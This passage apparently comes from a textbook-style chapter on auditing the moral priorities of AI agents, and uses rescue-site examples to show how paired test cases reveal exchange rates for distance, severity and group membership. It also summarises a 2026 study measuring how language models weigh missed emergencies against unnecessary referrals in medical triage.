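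With only two options, rescaling the scores so that the gap between the options is the same size under each theory makes the agent follow whichever theory has more than half the confidence. The agent then goes to South even if South is only trivially better under that theory and disastrous under the other. The designer must decide whether a theory should count for more when more is at stake under it, and none of the theories in the mixture can give a neutral answer.

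### An audit with paired cases

An auditor can test a trained agent's priorities without reading its reward. The auditor presents two cases that differ in one feature, then keeps changing that feature until the agent switches from one person or group to another. The switching point gives an exchange rate, which the auditor compares with the rescue service's written policy. In the two-site example, the tests might look like this:

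| Feature | What the auditor changes | What stays fixed | What a switch measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | People at South | Each person's survival chances | How many people at South outweigh the one at North |
| Severity | Survival chances at North, from 0.2 without help and 0.7 with it to 0.4 and 0.9 | The gain of 0.5 | Priority for being badly off, apart from benefit |
| Distance | Steps to South | Survival chances | The discount for delay |
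| Age | Age of the person at North | Survival chances | The weight of youth or remaining years |
| Group | Ethnicity of the person at North | Everything else | Unequal treatment |

The severity test can distinguish two theories that a simple count of lives would not tell apart. An agent that maximises expected survivors goes to South in both versions, because helping at North always adds 0.5 expected survivors. An ex ante prioritarian agent that sums the square roots of people's survival probabilities goes to North in the original version. It goes to South in the new one, because helping the person at North adds only √0.9 − √0.4 = 0.32 to that sum, compared with 0.35 at South.

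The auditor has to distinguish the agent's predictions from its priorities. An agent may avoid distant victims because it has learned that they usually die, even if the auditor's simulation gives them a good chance of survival. So either the agent's state must include the survival chances, or the auditor must find out what the agent predicts. Some priorities also depend on history. The ventilator agent of Li and colleagues favours whichever group is behind in its running totals, so an auditor who always started with equal totals could miss this preference.

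The service also has to write down a policy precise enough to test. With START, for example, an auditor could check only the order of the categories. The usual policy on group membership is simple, since membership should not move the switching point at all.

### Finding the price of distance

Suppose a rescue service's policy is to save as many lives as possible, and to count distance only if it lowers someone's chance of survival. The auditor moves South farther away and keeps everyone's survival chances the same. Going to South still adds 0.6 expected lives and going to North adds 0.5, so the policy requires the agent to go to South at any distance from which it can arrive in time.

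The agent goes to South when South is 10 steps away but to North when South is 11 steps away. It gives up 0.1 expected lives to save six steps of travel, but not to save five. Near this point, it therefore treats one step as worth between 0.017 and 0.02 lives, whereas the policy sets the value at zero.

This result doesn't identify the cause, because a discount factor of 0.97, a step penalty of 0.018 or an episode limit of 10 steps would each produce the same switch. The auditor can distinguish them by doubling the number of people at both sites and, in a separate test, moving North from 5 steps away to 2. The table gives the greatest distance at which the agent still goes to South.

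| Cause | Original case | Twice as many people | North 2 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor of 0.97 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Step penalty of 0.018 | 10 | 16 | 7 |
| Episode limit of 10 steps | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The designer can then change the right setting, by raising the discount factor, removing the penalty or allowing longer runs. The same reward can produce different agents, so the auditor should test the agent the service will use and retest it after retraining.

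### An audit of language models

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to audit six language models, each at three levels of reasoning. The audit used 1,248 versions of medical cases. In one query, a model estimated the probability that the patient needed emergency care, and in a separate query it recommended what the patient should do. The researchers then calculated how many times worse a missed emergency would have to be than an unnecessary referral to best explain the model's recommendations, given its own estimates. For example, a model that recommends emergency care whenever its estimate is above 1 in 11 behaves as if a missed emergency were ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

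Without instructions, the models' ratios ranged from moderate to strong emphasis on avoiding missed emergencies, and they changed with the level of reasoning. A user could not have known them in advance. The study followed an earlier finding that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of clear emergencies while sending about 10% of other patients to emergency care unnecessarily. The researchers could not test the service itself, so they tested GPT-5-mini, which it reportedly used. Telling this model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, without increasing unnecessary referrals.

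A different threshold could not explain all of the service's errors. Even at the same rate of unnecessary referrals, it caught fewer emergencies than it could have caught using GPT-5-mini's probability estimates. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the service may not have followed a consistent exchange rate. An audit of a rescue agent could find the same inconsistency, for example if the agent's switching point for distance varied unpredictably between similar maps.

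The researchers also gave the models cost ratios from 1:100 to 100:1 and measured how closely each model followed them. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering mostly came close to the stated ratios. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and the DeepSeek models without reasoning hardly changed their answers. Two Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extreme ratios. A service that tells such a model to use a ratio of 100:1 may therefore get a much smaller one, and would have to audit the model to find out.
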